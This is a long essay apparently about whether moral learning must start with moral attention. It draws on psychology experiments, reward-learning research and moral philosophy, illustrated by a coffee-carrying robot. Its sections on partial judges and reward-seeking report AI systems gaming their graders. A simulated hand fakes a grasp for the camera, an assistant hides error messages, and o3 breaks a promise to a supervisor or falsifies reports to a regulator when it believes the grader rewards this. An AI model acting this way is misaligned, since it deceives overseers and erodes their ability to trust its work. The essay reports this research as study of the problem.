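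Some players had a partner with a different false rule, for instance one who avoided all bees with antennae. Such a partner approaches spotted bees that have no antennae, which is the evidence that someone afraid of spots needs. Fewer than 10% of players used this evidence when they only watched their partner, and just over 30% did when they also read the partner's rule. About another 15% dropped their own false rule and adopted the partner's.

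The groups are small, but being told the rule helped much more than watching. The coffee robot's owner gives it the less useful kind of help, because she takes detours without stating the rule behind them.

### Rewards that could be for anything

In the bee game, everyone can at least see the features that matter. In *When Money Is Not Enough*, Manley, Dayan and Diedrichsen (2014) studied what people learn from rewards when they don't suspect which feature the rewards depend on. Participants held a robotic arm and reached towards an arc-shaped target, earning a penny for each hit. They had to reach the right distance, and as far as they knew, any direction would do. In fact, their chance of a reward depended on the direction, rising from about 20% at one edge of a ten-degree band to about 80% at the other. The band moved with each person's average direction so that everyone would sample all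 of it.

The researchers didn't tell 18 people that the direction of their reaches mattered. Five of them realised that it did, and shifted their reaches by an average of 8.2 degrees towards the better side. The other 13 shifted by less than half a degree. To check whether the five were simply better learners, the researchers told another five people at the start that some directions might be easier than others. This second group shifted by 13.8 degrees.

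People who knew about direction also varied it more, which gave them more to learn from, but this did not seem to explain the whole difference. Manley and colleagues suggest that attention also affects how people use a reward. The unaware participants said they had been thinking about the speed of the reach, the posture of the arm and the grip, and a penny might have been due to any of these. If they credited it to their grip, they learned nothing about direction.

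People may still be able to learn from reward without awareness. The study's groups were tiny, and each block lasted only 80 reaches. The unaware participants did learn a little when the researchers added random errors to what they saw on the worse side, so that their movements no longer matched the results. Manley and colleagues suggest trying much longer training.

### What carries over to machines

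Attention takes effort for the farmer, but most neural networks have no comparable constraint. A network that receives a whole camera image computes with every part of it, including the part that shows the child, and training can adjust how it uses any part. This resembles the version of Hanna and colleagues' model in which attention takes no effort and the farmer learns everything. Training can also run for millions of attempts, which is often enough for the network to learn even a faint connection between an action and its reward from noisy data.

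But the farmer with free attention learns everything only because he remembers every input. A robot that has no sensor able to detect the child, or that logs each delivery time but throws away the video, is no better off than a farmer who never looks at his pods. If the robot stores its video, engineers can search the old recordings for sleeping children once someone thinks to, whereas the farmer can't go back and weigh last year's pods.

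Exploration is a harder problem. The learner in Rich and Gureckis's simulation was a computer program, and it fell into the trap because it got feedback only on what it chose. Byrnes points out in a reply beneath his post that an agent that never stops learning doesn't stay long in unfamiliar situations, because each one becomes part of its experience. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations the agent deliberately avoids. Both apply in the living room, where the robot can't undo a burn and learns nothing more about a route it avoids. Engineers often make agents act at random now and then so that they try options they would otherwise avoid, but this would be dangerous for a robot carrying hot coffee near a child. They could instead let the robot practise in a simulator and show it the outcome of every route, including the ones it didn't take. It would learn about the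 danger to the child only if they thought to include a child and hot coffee in the simulation.

Some learning programs that ration attention can lose an important feature because it helps to predict only one of several outcomes. *Why Shared Attention Vectors Fail* (Dome, 2026) examines models of human learning that give each feature a single attention weight and use it to predict several outcomes at once. Each outcome raises the weight if the feature helps to predict it and lowers it otherwise, though never below zero. Suppose a robot uses such a model to predict delivery time, battery use, noise, carpet wear and injuries. A sleeping child helps it to predict only injuries. If each outcome changes the weight equally, the four decreases outweigh the one increase, and the weight on the child can fall to zero even though the child is the best predictor of injuries.

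In Dome's simulations, the shared weights all fell to zero, even for useful features. Giving each feature a separate weight for each outcome solved the problem. This fix would protect any feature that matters a great deal to one outcome and not at all to the others, so it is not specific to morality. It does require injuries to be one of the outcomes.

Even a network that receives every pixel and forgets nothing may learn to rely on an easier cue than the child. If the laptop and the child always appear together, the laptop may be easier to learn because it has a fixed shape and a bright screen, while a child under a blanket can look like a cushion.

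## What goes wrong when teacher and learner notice different things?

A robot that attributes its owner's route to the laptop when she is thinking about the child can still predict her route perfectly, as long as the laptop and the child are both in the room. Researchers can't directly observe a real owner's reasons, so they have studied such mistakes in simulations, where they decide what the teacher cares about and can see what the learner picked up instead.

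### A spoon behind the head

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in learning from comparisons. It used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The teacher was a program that always picked the better of two runs according to a true reward function. To vary the runs, the researchers took a robot that already did the task well and replaced anywhere from none to all of its moves with random ones. They compared every pair among 324 runs, for a total of 52,326 comparisons.

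A neural network learned a reward function from these comparisons, and a new robot practised for a million steps to maximise that reward.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The network did well on comparisons it had never seen, so it had not just memorised its training data. Too little practice doesn't explain the failures either. In the feeding task, the new robot averaged 277 on the learned reward function, while a robot trained on the true reward averaged only 124. On the true reward, the new robot scored −27 and the other robot scored 129.

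The feeding robot went wrong because nearly every run in the data brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The true reward depended partly on how far the spoon was from the mouth, in any direction. The network instead learned to give more reward the further back the spoon was. Suppose each centimetre changes the reward by one point, ignoring the rest of the task. With the spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, both rules give −20, and at the mouth both give 0. With the spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true rule gives −20 again, but the learned rule gives +20. A robot trained on the learned rule would therefore be rewarded for carrying the food past the person's face and behind the head.

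In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast-moving joints had gone with slightly higher rewards in the data, so the network gave a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly affected its predictions, because no arm in the data moved very fast. But training pushes the robot toward whatever scores highest, and by spinning it could collect the bonus without limit. Accuracy on new comparisons doesn't protect against this, because those comparisons come from the same kinds of run as the old ones, and the trained robot behaves differently from the robots in those runs.

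### Would a better list of features help?

Tien and colleagues knew which features affected the true reward, so they could remove distractors such as joint angles and joint speeds. In the reaching task, this drastically improved the robot's performance, and the robot did worse the more distractors they left in. This is good evidence that a learner benefits when somebody has already selected the right features.

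But removing distractors didn't help the feeding robot. The teacher did care about the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, and the network had attended to it but learned the wrong rule. In the scratching task, the network had all the measurements it needed but failed even with the distractors removed, because a proper scratch depends on a combination of them. The tool has to touch the itch, at a new point each time, without pressing too hard. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched. "The child might get burned" similarly combines the heat of the coffee, the height of the mug and the distance to the sofa, and a robot could measure all three without putting them together.

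Sometimes the teacher judges by something the learner can't detect. When the researchers hid the food from the reward network but let the teacher keep judging by it, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The reward network needed to detect the food to learn what to reward, even though the robot didn't need to detect it to act. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without detecting the food.

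### More comparisons, or different ones

More data of the same kind helped in one task. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then to 60%. Success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%, and at scratching from 0% to 1%. When the researchers made about 3% of the teacher's answers wrong, extra comparisons seemed to make results worse.

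The feeding robot apparently needed comparisons in which the teacher objects to the spoon going behind the head. One way to get them is to let the robot misbehave and then ask the teacher about it. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues took ten runs from the latest robot, compared them with each other and with the old runs, retrained, and repeated this cycle 50 times. The robot still did badly. This is surprising because Christiano and colleagues had succeeded with a similar cycle on most of their tasks. It's unclear why the results differed.

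Another possibility is to choose the comparisons more carefully. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds with a misleading cue in each. In three of them, the agent must carry a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent always goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a reliable sign of success, so a learner may conclude that the point is to keep the water still. An agent that has learned this can stop anywhere. A run in which an obstacle halts the agent halfway distinguishes still water from success, because the water is calm but the agent hasn't reached the goal.

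Their method asks the teacher to rank the runs whose ordering would provide the most information about the learner's reward function. It beat ordinary training on average in all six worlds, mostly because it settled on the misleading cue less often. In the world with a strip of lava, for instance, the average score rose from 8.7 to 17.7. Each figure comes from only five training runs, and Chen and colleagues say their statistical evidence is not particularly strong. Still, the method didn't require anyone to identify ripples as a distractor, only uncertainty about whether they were one and runs whose ranking could help resolve it.

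A correct reward function doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* as a famous example of doing the right thing for the wrong reason. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The program stays competent in new levels but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. The reward was right every time, so a better teacher would have made no difference. More levels with the coin on the right wouldn't have helped either, but levels with the coin elsewhere would have distinguished the two goals.

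### Long, polite and vague

Reward models for chatbots make the same mistake about style, and may reward a coffee plan for being long and polite instead of for going around the child. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark where style no longer helps identify the better answer at the hardest level, and many reward models do little better than chance at that level.

The size of the problem depends on the cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed answers in one respect at a time and compared how often reward models and people preferred the altered version. Their preferences differed most over vagueness and jargon, by more than 50%, and least over structure such as lists, by about 15%. A reward model that favours lists may have learned that people like lists, but a preference for vagueness is harder to explain that way.

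The learner picks up some of these cues because they correlate with approval in the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the answers that judges choose. Rubrics can also favour length. In one set that the paper cites, criteria for including something carried 90% of the points, and longer answers met more of those criteria. A rubric that gives points for mentioning the child, the laptop and the rug would favour a long plan, regardless of where it sends the robot.

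The paper's main point is that when engineers correct for one cue, the language model tends to exploit others. If they stop a reward model from favouring length, the language model can still raise its score by agreeing with the user or sounding confident. There are many such cues, and some are hard to anticipate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that even state-of-the-art reward models respond to the writing style of particular language models. A chatbot could therefore get inflated scores because its reward model was built from the same base model and favours its phrasing.

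Additional ordinary comparisons will mostly contain the same correlations. A more useful comparison would set a courteous plan that takes the coffee past the child against a curt one that goes round, with a judge who reads both properly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to produce such pairs without guessing every cue in advance. It analysed 50 pairs of answers that a reward model had scored and identified six suspicious patterns, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training on data aimed at patterns of this kind made three reward models more robust to superficial cues and largely preserved their general accuracy. A program can therefore find cues that nobody had listed, but deciding that a cue is superficial still requires a view about what makes an answer good, since readers sometimes need a number attached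 to an uncertain claim.

### The teacher who missed the child

So far the teacher has known what it was judging. Now suppose the child is asleep under a blanket, and the owner mistakes the blanket for laundry and walks straight past with hot coffee. If the robot has recognised the child and assumes the owner has too, it will conclude that she doesn't mind carrying hot drinks past children.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that inverse reinforcement learning almost always makes this assumption. People plan with a construal, a simplified picture of the situation that may leave things out. In the paper's example, someone waiting to cross a road doesn't realise she is standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes she knows about the lane might infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

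Their remedy is to infer the reward function and the construal together:

P(R, C | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, C) × P(R, C)

Here R is a candidate reward function and C is a candidate model of the environment that the person may have used to plan. The ordinary method sets C to the true model and infers only R.

In the paper's main example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will think she prefers fast food.

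An example with invented numbers shows how the joint inference avoids the mistake. Suppose Alice goes to her favourite place 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and always goes to the fast-food place when she thinks it is the only one she can reach. On the first morning, the bakery has a stall on the open street, and she buys her coffee there. On the next two mornings, the bakery is open only in the courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food place.

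| Alice prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Chance of all three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.950 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.050 |

An observer who assumes she knows about the building uses only the two "Yes" rows and concludes with 95% confidence that she prefers fast food. An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely concludes with 91% confidence that she prefers the bakery.

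Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with walkers on a grid, some of whom didn't realise they could cross light-coloured squares. In the hardest case, a walker reached its preferred goal in only one of three grids. The joint method inferred the walker's preference correctly, while the ordinary method confidently inferred the wrong one.

A hundred more mornings with the bakery open only in the courtyard would make the ordinary observer more confident in the wrong answer. The other observer would learn little from them, and without the first morning would end up at even odds between the two preferences. A morning when Alice can plainly see that both places are open would help. The observer could also ask her whether she has tried the door.

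### How bad can the mistake be?

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the harm. It applies to the difference, measured by reward on the true task, between behaviour learned with the construal taken into account and behaviour learned without it:

difference ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

R_max is the size of the largest reward for a single step, and γ is again how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The mismatch measures how wrong the person is about where a step leads, on a scale from 0 to 2, at the point where they are most wrong. The first part of the formula is 90 times R_max when γ = 0.9 and 9,900 times R_max when γ = 0.99, so the limit grows very quickly as people plan further ahead.

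If she wrongly believes that a door is locked, the mismatch is 2. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ equal to 0.9, the limit is then 180, but no two behaviours in such a task can differ by more than 20. The formula therefore rules nothing out in the bakery example. It would be informative only if her picture were already nearly right, with a mismatch below about 0.2. The simulations are better evidence that ignoring construals does real damage.

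People seem to allow for construals when they watch each other. Rane and colleagues showed 100 people replays of walkers on the grid, and asked whether each walker realised that the light squares were passable and which goal the walker preferred. Their answers about preferences were much closer to the joint method than to the ordinary one. (Being asked what the walker realised may have prompted them to take it into account.)

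The simulation contained only two possible construals, too few to show a weakness in the joint method. With enough construals, a robot can explain anything the owner does as an oversight. If she walks past a child in plain view every day, the robot should eventually find it more believable that she doesn't mind than that she hasn't noticed, but how soon depends on the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same freedom in explanations of people's mistakes. A record of where she was looking would help, because it is evidence of what she noticed and depends little on what she values.

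The blanket example is also a problem for the idea that a robot can learn what to notice entirely from its owner's behaviour. To discount the route she took that morning, the robot must have noticed the child when she didn't. It could have learned to notice the child on other mornings, or from other people, but not from that demonstration.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Someone who judges an AI system's work often sees only part of it. In an early OpenAI experiment with human comparisons, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In a 2024 mathematical analysis, Leon Lang and colleagues showed that training on ratings from people who see only part of the work can favour systems that make their work look better than it was, and systems that spend effort showing off work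 that was already fine. In one of their examples, an assistant that installs software can earn a better rating by hiding the error messages from its user.

The judge may also see the whole answer but have too little time to check it. In another 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to assess a language model's answers to difficult reading questions and programming problems. Training the model on human approval did not make it better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs. A confident tone is an obvious way to persuade a judge who can't check the answer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* lists overconfidence among the cues that current reward models favour.

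Hiring more judges to look at the same video or read the same answer doesn't solve this, because they all miss the same thing. They need a second camera, the error log or time to run the program. If they can't have these, the learner can allow for what the judge could see, much as the joint method allows for what Alice knew. Lang and colleagues found that this is sometimes enough to recover what the judge wanted, but in other cases the ambiguity remains no matter how many judgements the learner collects.

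### When the model attends to the grader

A capable model can also learn about who or what is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. The grader might be a reward model, a set of tests for code or a monitoring program. They once asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

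As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave in the same way. Telling the model that the grader wants something different is a poor test, because it may not believe this, or may recognise the test and choose the answer that will look good. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed through further training:

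1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

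The documents have to give two parties conflicting preferences because, in earlier trials, models that had read about only one party's preference assumed that the others shared it. A model that complied with the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this test to four versions of o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The researchers first used harmless programming habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties.

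They then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

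Someone who tested only the copies in the last column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

The method seems to measure what it is supposed to. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party, and the method identified the right party in most tests, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The method also detected a large change in an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. But the trend in o3 may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

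### Why variety may not help

The feeding robot and the CoinRun program needed more varied training, but variety may make reward-seeking worse. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly predicts its grader's judgments will score well on every new kind of task, so training never penalises it, while other goals may stop working when the task changes. *Physics of RL* makes this argument with a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test such arguments.

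If the argument about variety is right, there is reason to doubt that a learner biased only towards whatever predicts reward will eventually discover that children matter. The grader determines every reward, while the child affects only a few, so such a learner has more reason to study the grader. Some further bias seems necessary, at least for models that can work out how they are trained. This could be a bias towards moral features, but a disposition to care about what people want, rather than what they happen to reward, would also do.

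It is hard to say what data would correct a reward-seeking model. Developers can't just add examples in which the grader is wrong, because training would reward the grader's answer. They can make the grader more accurate, which removes many of the conflicts but leaves open what the model will do when it thinks nothing is grading it. They can also look beyond behaviour. Anthropic, for example, monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including ones where it had written nothing about grading. Evidence like this, or from tests that change a model's beliefs, can reveal a problem, but training the model to pass those tests would turn them into another grader.

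## Must moral learning begin with moral attention?

The claim that moral learning must begin with moral attention draws on a general point about experience and on several accounts of how good people see their situations. Psychologists and philosophers of science made the general point without morality in mind. It is easier to defend than the moral accounts, but the claim needs both.

### Dogs in the Vatican

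In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James objects to philosophers such as Herbert Spencer, who treated the mind as passively shaped by experience. If they were right, any creatures exposed to the same things for long enough would end up with the same mind. James argues instead that "only those items which I notice shape my mind". He imagines dogs bred for generations among the Vatican's marble statues. They would never become judges of sculpture, because it doesn't interest them, but they would know the smells at the foot of the pedestals better than any human keeper.

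This is a good argument that exposure alone is not enough, but it does not show that the dogs would need an interest in sculpture. In 1995 the psychologists Shigeru Watanabe, Junko Sakamoto and Masumi Wakita used food to train pigeons to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso, and the birds could then sort paintings they had never seen. The pigeons presumably cared about the food and not about the paintings. An animal can learn to attend to one thing because it predicts something quite different that the animal cares about. James allows that interests have a natural origin, though he thinks they shape experience more than experience shapes them.

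In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), the philosopher Karl Popper recalls telling physics students in Vienna to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Nobody can follow the bare instruction "observe!", because observing requires a question or an interest that makes some things worth writing down.

Popper used a similar argument against David Hume, who thought that people come to expect things because they have experienced them repeatedly. No two events are exactly alike, so one event repeats another only for a creature that treats them as similar. In Popper's example, some puppies sniffed a lit cigarette once and ran away. A few days later they ran from a rolled-up piece of white paper, which they treated as the same thing. Earlier repetitions can't explain why the puppies grouped the two together, because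 to experience those repetitions the puppies would already have had to treat different events as similar.

Popper stops this regress with inborn expectations. A newborn "expects" to be fed, in the sense that it is ready to respond to food, and it is also disposed to look for regularities. Such expectations can be wrong, since a newborn may be abandoned. Mitchell's argument about the blocks showed that a learner needs some bias. Popper's adds that at least one bias must be inborn, because every learned bias depends on an earlier one and every life has a beginning. But his argument doesn't require any inborn bias to be moral, since hunger and a disposition to look for regularities would be enough to stop the regress.

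### A mother-in-law looks again

The best-known moral example comes from Iris Murdoch's essay "The Idea of Perfection". Maden (2024) quotes it at length in *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law*. A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, vulgar, undignified and tiresomely juvenile, but she behaves perfectly towards her and hides her opinion. Then M begins to suspect that she herself is snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch suggests imagining that D has emigrated or died in the meantime, so that nothing changes except in M's mind.

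M is in much the same position as the seaweed farmers, who had the results of their trials but did not learn from them until someone drew their attention to pod size. She had all the evidence about D years before she learned anything from it.

Jamieson (2020), in *The Case of M and D in Context*, explains that Murdoch argued against two views common among philosophers of the time. One was that a change of mind matters morally only if it affects what someone does. The other was that moral words express attitudes and do not describe anything. If M has learned something about D that matters, both views are wrong.

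It's less clear that M has learned something. She could have talked herself into liking D, and the only reason to think otherwise is Murdoch's stipulation that the second picture is more accurate. Panizza (2019), in *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience*, discusses a further doubt, that M may see what she always saw but draw different conclusions from it, so quickly that it feels like seeing. Panizza thinks Murdoch can answer this, because the concepts people use already shape what they perceive. This dispute matters little to the question of how people learn, since on either view M now interprets the same facts differently.

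The philosopher Stanley Cavell doubted that the example shows anything general. M gets over her snobbery about one person, but nothing suggests that she sees herself or her own possibilities differently. Jamieson concedes that the example alone is open to this objection, but replies by drawing on Murdoch's other writings. To see D justly, M has to stop relying on the conventional words that come to her first and be humble enough to suspect that the fault is hers. Both changes would also affect how she saw other people.

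M is an adult who knows what snobbery and jealousy are and wants to be fair. So even if Jamieson is right, the example shows how someone with a moral education can go on learning, but not how a moral education begins.

Murdoch also means more by "attention" than selecting features. She took the word from the French philosopher Simone Weil and uses it to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". If all moral learning required this kind of attention, only people who were already just and loving could learn to be just and loving.

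On Murdoch's account, moral learning need not begin with moral attention, because moral attention can grow out of attention to things with no moral importance. According to Gomes, in *Iris Murdoch on God, Good, and the Limits of Science*, Murdoch starts from Freud's idea that the mind is naturally selfish and asks what could turn it outwards. Part of her answer is attention to beauty in art or nature. Panizza notes that Murdoch also values the Zen practice of looking closely at stones and insects, partly because it trains people to see other people properly.

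### Knowing when a rule applies

Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, has a more direct argument for specifically moral attention. Kant's test for an action is whether everyone could act on the same principle, so applying it requires a description of the action. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man pumps poisoned water into a house full of Nazis. He is moving his arm, working a pump, topping up the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. All four descriptions are true, but only the last makes it obvious that the action raises a moral question.

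Herman's solution is what she calls rules of moral salience. They pick out features, such as deceit or injury, that a person must take into account, and a person needs them before applying any principle. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, stresses that these are not themselves moral rules. People learn them through upbringing, and they vary across cultures.

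Herman makes a good case that moral judgement needs specifically moral selection, because the man could be as alert as possible in general and still not know which description to test. But her argument is about the order of steps within a judgement, and a person may acquire the abilities in a different order. A doctor has to recognise a rash before she can apply a rule about treating it, and she learned to recognise rashes at medical school, largely from examples.

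In *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) compares the basic moral capacity to reading, which people have to learn, and says there is no need to decide whether the capacity is natural. The capacity starts with recognising that persons differ from things and that this difference gives reasons for acting. A culture then supplies a vocabulary of wrongs and injuries.

In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, Tsu (2020) argues that rules of salience are neither sufficient nor necessary for noticing what matters. Suppose a man promises his girlfriend that he will wear yellow shoelaces on their date. The colour of his laces now matters morally, though no sensible list of rules would mention it. Herman could say that a rule about promises covers the case. Tsu replies that a man who takes promises seriously may still be too tired to notice his laces. That shows only that the rule isn't sufficient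 for noticing.

Tsu argues that people can do without such rules, drawing on John McDowell's essay "Virtue and Reason" (1979), which describes a kind person. She reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it, and for that reason, so she must be aware of the requirement each time. A lioness defending her cubs may do the right thing by instinct, but the kind person has what McDowell calls a "reliable sensitivity" to what situations demand. She must also notice when fairness matters more than sparing someone's feelings, so McDowell thinks the separate virtues are aspects of one sensitivity. He does not believe that anyone could write this sensitivity out as a set of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* says that this kind of view, on which the relevant considerations cannot be codified, is prominent.

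If McDowell is right, being good consists mostly of moral attention. But he too is describing someone whose moral education has succeeded, and he attributes this attention to upbringing, which gives people a "second nature".

It is also unclear how much of goodness is noticing. The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that a person who notices bullying still has to decide whether to step in. Vaccarino Bremner answers that someone who sees it as bullying and not as teasing has already gone a long way towards deciding. That seems right for most people, but not for everyone. Panizza discusses a British newspaper columnist who wrote in 2015, after more than 400 migrants had drowned, that pictures of coffins and floating bodies would not make her care. Panizza thinks the columnist's perception is at fault, because she does not see the migrants as the kind of beings who call for compassion.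 But the columnist mentions the coffins and bodies herself, so she seems to have noticed the suffering and given it no weight. If so, pointing it out to her again would achieve little.

### When the same feature counts the other way

Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature which counts against an action in one case can count in favour of it in another. Vaccarino Bremner takes the following sequence from his work:

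1. If you are causing someone pain, you are doing something wrong.
2. If the pain is a legal punishment for a recognised offence, you are not.
3. If the person was unjustly convicted, you are doing something wrong after all.

By itself, this shows only that further facts can change the verdict, which nobody disputes. An opponent could say that pain always counts against punishing someone, and that in the second case the offence outweighs it. Dancy's view is easier to accept in the case of pleasure. People's enjoyment of an event usually counts in its favour, but the crowd's enjoyment of a public hanging seems to make the hanging worse.

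If Dancy is right, people need to be able to notice what matters case by case. This seems to support putting moral attention first, but it also makes it hard to see how anyone could fix the right kind of attention in advance. If shoelaces can matter, no finite list of features, innate or learned, will cover everything that does. And if a feature can count either way, a learner who attends to it still has to find out which way it counts in each case.

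A learner could start with, at most, a set of defaults. Herman gives pain as an example. Even someone too tired or stressed to think clearly can treat the fact that she is causing pain as a reason to stop until she knows more. A default like this is sometimes wrong, as it would be for a dentist, but it is far better than having none, and the learner can add exceptions with experience.

### Moral sensitivity from general learning

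The philosopher Peter Railton argues that people need no special moral faculty to become sensitive to what matters morally. His 2017 paper "Moral Learning" builds on research showing how much people and animals can use general abilities to learn about causes and values from experience.

He compares this to finding one's way around. An animal with a map of the whole area can work out a new route when its usual one is blocked, but an animal that remembers only its own routes is lost. Railton thinks children form a similar map of the people around them. A small child depends on others for almost everything, so she has good reason to learn what they want, what hurts them and who tends to help whom. To predict them well, she needs a model of what is good or bad for each of them, not only for herself. She can also imagine herself in someone else's position and use her own feelings to work out theirs.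 A child who can do all this has learned to notice much of what is morally relevant, such as that somebody is about to get hurt, even though nobody has taught her that it is a moral matter.

Railton's account has an advantage over any that relies wholly on upbringing. People brought up in a cruel society sometimes come to see that it is cruel, which is hard to explain if they can notice only what their elders taught them to notice. On Railton's account, they can learn it from what happens to the victims. Vaccarino Bremner also worries about deriving moral sensitivity solely from upbringing or culture, and looks to Kant to explain how people revise their principles when they meet a case that no existing principle fits.

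The weak point is the step from knowing what hurts people to caring about it. A successful con artist can know very well what other people want and fear without minding that he hurts them. Byrnes raised the same difficulty for agents that learn from experience, using the example of watching Ahmed buy an ice cream. Railton relies on empathy for this step, since a child who uses her own feelings to imagine someone's pain may find the pain unpleasant herself. But then his learner starts with a disposition to feel some of what others feel, as well as a general ability to find patterns.

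Whether that disposition is a "moral" bias depends partly on what "moral" means. It makes people attend more to how others feel than to the colour of the sofa, which is roughly what the strong reading of the claim requires. But it includes no idea of right and wrong, and it can lead people to favour whoever is in front of them. Experiments with infants provide some evidence about how much of it is present at birth.

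Railton thinks artificial systems could also learn to respond to morally relevant features without anyone programming them with a complete moral theory. The confidence trickster is an even greater worry here, because a system can model people's feelings accurately without having any of its own.

### How does attention begin?

If moral attention has to come before moral learning, something has to explain where the attention comes from. The difficulty takes four steps:

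1. Nobody can learn from a moral example without attending to its morally relevant features.
2. People are not born attending to those features.
3. So they have to learn to attend to them.
4. They could learn this only from moral examples, which they cannot yet learn from.

At least one of these steps must be wrong, since people do learn. People who think moral attention is inborn will reject the second. The fourth is also open to doubt, and philosophers have described at least three ways people might learn to attend to moral features without already attending to them.

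Aristotle faced a version of this problem when he considered an objection to his view that people become just by doing just things, namely that they would already have to be just to do them. He replied that a person can write something grammatical at a teacher's prompting before she knows any grammar. Suppose the coffee robot's owner also has a seven-year-old daughter, who carries her hot chocolate past the sofa where her little brother is asleep. Her mother tells her to go round. At first the girl relies on her mother to notice him, but after enough mornings she goes round without being told.

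The girl's route doesn't show what she has learned to notice, because it fits a rule about her brother, a rule about the sofa and a rule about doing what her mother says. Her mother can narrow this down by letting her pass when the sofa is empty and stopping her when her brother is asleep on the rug. The girl can learn from the correction without understanding that it is a moral one, as long as she cares whether her mother is pleased, much as the pigeons cared about food.

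Habit can therefore direct her attention to her brother, but it may leave her caring only about her mother's approval. Herman describes adults who experience morality as a kind of internal police force and work out how much guilt they can tolerate to do what they want. She thinks such people can exist, but that their moral development has gone wrong.

Upbringing involves more than training in habits. Susana Cadilha asks how, on McDowell's view, anyone could acquire a reason to act that is unconnected to anything that already motivates them. McDowell answers that a good upbringing, or something like a conversion later in life, can bring people to see reasons that no argument from their existing desires would have given them, but this answer doesn't explain how that happens.

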